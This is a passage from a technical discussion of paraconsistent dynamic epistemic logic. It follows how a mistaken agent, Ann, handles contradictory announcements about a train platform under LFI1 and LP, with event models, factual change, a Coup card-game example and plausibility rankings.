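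Statements about Ann's beliefs can also take the third value. Since p has the value "both" at one of her accessible worlds and is not simply false at any, Bp has the value "both", and so does its negation. "Ann believes p" and "Ann does not believe p" therefore both hold, even before the announcement. In *Paraconsistent Dynamics*, Girard and Tanaka (2016) acknowledge the same consequence for knowledge in their three-valued logic. They reject a classical definition of knowledge because they think it would bring back explosion.

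### Two ways the old law returns

The proof that a true denial makes a mistaken agent believe everything relied on the equivalence [¬φ!]⊥ ↔ φ. In LFI1, the announcement of ¬φ is impossible only where φ is true and not both, so the right-hand side becomes φ ∧ ∘φ. The rest of the proof then gives

B(φ ∧ ∘φ) → [¬φ!]B⊥.

An agent who believes that φ is true and free of conflict still comes to believe everything when she hears ¬φ. Ann in the original example was such an agent, because she considered only the world pq possible. The repair therefore works only if the modeller includes the conflicting world in advance among those she considers possible.

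The second form of the law concerns what the loudspeaker says. In LFI1, ¬p leaves open that p holds too. To exclude p, a speaker has to announce ¬p ∧ ∘p, "it is false that the train leaves from platform 1, and there is no conflict about it". This sentence is false wherever p is true or both, so

Bφ → [(¬φ ∧ ∘φ)!]B⊥.

If Ann hears the stronger sentence, she loses both pq and ±pq and believes everything. Carnielli and colleagues show that "¬φ ∧ ∘φ" has all the properties of classical negation, and it is closer to what station staff mean when they correct a passenger. Ann therefore avoids believing everything only when the correction is too weak to rule out her mistake.

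Announcing the stronger sentence after Ann has accepted the weaker one does not help. She is then left with only the world ±pq, and any announcement either keeps that world or deletes it. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch reach the same result with their card player Anne after her opponent Cath makes two contradictory statements. A further announcement that one of those statements is true and consistent removes all of Anne's arrows.

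### From the first three-valued announcements to event models

Girard and Tanaka were trying to solve a problem in belief revision theory. Without explosion, an agent can simply add a belief that contradicts her old ones, so the classical reason for separating revision from expansion disappears. Tanaka had shown in 2005 that AGM expansion and revision coincide in most paraconsistent logics. Yet people sometimes have to choose between contradictory beliefs. Girard and Tanaka argue that an agent may reasonably accept both p and ¬p while nothing favours either, but should drop one when she gets strong enough evidence.

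Girard and Tanaka work with LP, the "logic of paradox", which Graham Priest introduced in 1979. It has the same three values but no operator for consistency. It also lacks a conditional that supports the inference from "φ" and "if φ then ψ" to ψ, and the reduction axioms need one. Suppose that at some world p is both true and false, and q is only false. Announcing p does not delete that world, and q is still false there, so [p!]q is false. But ¬p ∨ q, LP's nearest equivalent to "if p then q", is both true and false. They therefore add a conditional that takes the value of its second part whenever its first part holds, and is true otherwise. With it, they prove reduction axioms for announcements that delete worlds and for lexicographic upgrade.

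They present both operations as revision rather than expansion, but only their second example clearly supports this. In the first, an announcement deletes a world where q is false, and the agent comes to know q. She did not know ¬q before, so she simply gains knowledge, as in any expansion. In the second, the agent believes ¬q because it is true at her most plausible world. An upgrade with p raises two worlds where q is true, and she replaces her belief in ¬q with a belief in q. The plausibility ranking makes this revision possible, and it does so in two-valued models too.

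In *Paraconsistent Belief Revision*, Carrara, Fazio and Pra Baldi (2022) also treat revision as a separate task. They define a revision operator for LP and prove that it satisfies a generalised version of the AGM postulates.

Rafael Ongaratto published a public announcement logic based on LFI1 in 2025. The 2026 paper by Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch proves that its logic of announcements has the same theorems as the 2025 logic, although the axioms differ. It then extends the logic to event models, in which different agents can receive different information, and to events that change facts. The resulting systems are complete, and a program can decide whether any formula is valid in them.

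The main technical difficulty was that two sentences can hold at the same worlds without being interchangeable. For example, •p and p ∧ ¬p hold at the same worlds, but where p is both true and false, ¬•p is only false while ¬(p ∧ ¬p) is both true and false. Each reduction axiom must therefore guarantee that its two sides always have the same value.

These results cover arbitrary Kripke models, S5 models, and models with symmetric and transitive arrows. They do not cover serial models, which are not closed under announcements in either two-valued or three-valued logic.

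### Settling the conflict by changing the fact

In the card game Coup, a player whom others catch lying about a card loses the round. Saying that one holds a card is therefore a different event from showing it. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch represent a simplified exchange in two stages:

1. Anne and Bill consider it possible that "Cath holds clubs" is true, false or both. Cath says that she does not hold clubs, which leaves "false" and "both". She then whispers to Bill whether this statement was reliable. The whisper is one of two events, with the preconditions ∘p and •p. Anne cannot tell them apart, but she knows that Bill can. In the example, Bill learns that the information conflicts.
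2. Bill challenges Cath to show her card, and it is a spade. In the model, this event has the precondition ¬p and makes p false wherever it occurs. All the remaining worlds now agree, so Anne and Bill both know that she does not hold clubs.

The second stage would also resolve Ann's conflicting beliefs about p. If a member of staff shows her the departure board, an event of this kind turns ±pq into a world where p is false and q is true. She then believes ¬p and q, and no longer believes p.

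This is an odd way to represent learning, because Cath held a spade all along and Ann's train was never going to leave from platform 1. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch reply that Cath is part of the environment, so new information from her counts as a change in the factual information. On that reading, p describes what the sources report about the card, and reports can change. This suits a database. But if p describes only reports about the platform, then Ann's model does not contain the platform itself, and nobody can use it to say that she was wrong. Santos (2020) makes this restriction explicit in *A Four-Valued Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, where agents know only about the available evidence, which may conflict, and not about the facts.

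Factual change would also correct Ann without a third truth value. In her original model, every arrow leads to pq. If an event with no precondition makes p false at every world, pq becomes a world where p is false and q is true, so she consistently believes ¬p and q. The event amounts to announcing that the train has moved to another platform. A passenger who accepts this gets to the right platform, but she thinks her old belief was true until a moment ago. If the staff are mistaken and the event makes p true instead, again with no precondition, then p becomes true even at the actual world, which means that the train moves to platform 1.

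Cath herself is harder to model. She knows her own card, so it is unclear what she should consider possible at the world where p is both:

- If she considers only that world possible, she is confused about her own card. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch compare her to a colour-blind player who sees the card as both red and green.
- If she has no arrows there, she believes everything, as a crashed or faulty process would. Anne can then recover by seeing the card, but Cath also needs a new arrow, and their logic has no operation that adds one.

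Neither option represents a player who lies deliberately and knows exactly what she holds. The second cannot distinguish lies from errors. The paper leaves the full analysis of Coup to later work.

### How contained contradictions score

The model needs more worlds to handle a second correction. If Ann considers only pq and ±pq possible and hears ¬q, she loses both worlds and believes everything. To allow for corrections to both the platform and the time, the modeller must include four worlds, one for each combination of "true" and "both" for p and q. Ann can then hear ¬p and ¬q in either order, and she ends up with contradictory beliefs about each. The number of worlds doubles with every further fact that might be corrected.

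Changing the facts after each announcement turns these contradictions into two true beliefs, but it also removes every world where p holds. If the first announcement was a mistake and someone then truthfully announces p, Ann believes everything.

| Test | Announcement alone | Announcement, then factual change |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays consistent. | Fails, but she does not believe everything | Contradictory at first, then passes |
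| She accepts the correction. | Believes ¬p, but also p | Passes |
| She keeps unrelated beliefs, such as q. | Passes if the surviving world has no conflict about q | Same |
| She can be corrected again. | Gains a new contradiction each time | Passes for a second fact; an announcement cannot restore p |

The results in the first column assume that the model contains the necessary "both" worlds and that nobody announces that a correction is free of conflict.

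Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch mention soft information as another way to settle a conflict, but prefer the more economical models without rankings. A ranking would, however, solve Ann's remaining problems. Suppose she ranks pq as most plausible, then ±pq, then ¬pq. When she hears ¬p, ±pq becomes her most plausible world, so she believes both p and ¬p. If she then hears that ¬p is true and free of conflict, she rules out ±pq and believes ¬p and q, without any change in the facts. If she ranks ¬pq above ±pq, the first announcement is enough. The order of these two worlds represents how readily she gives up an earlier belief when the loudspeaker contradicts it.
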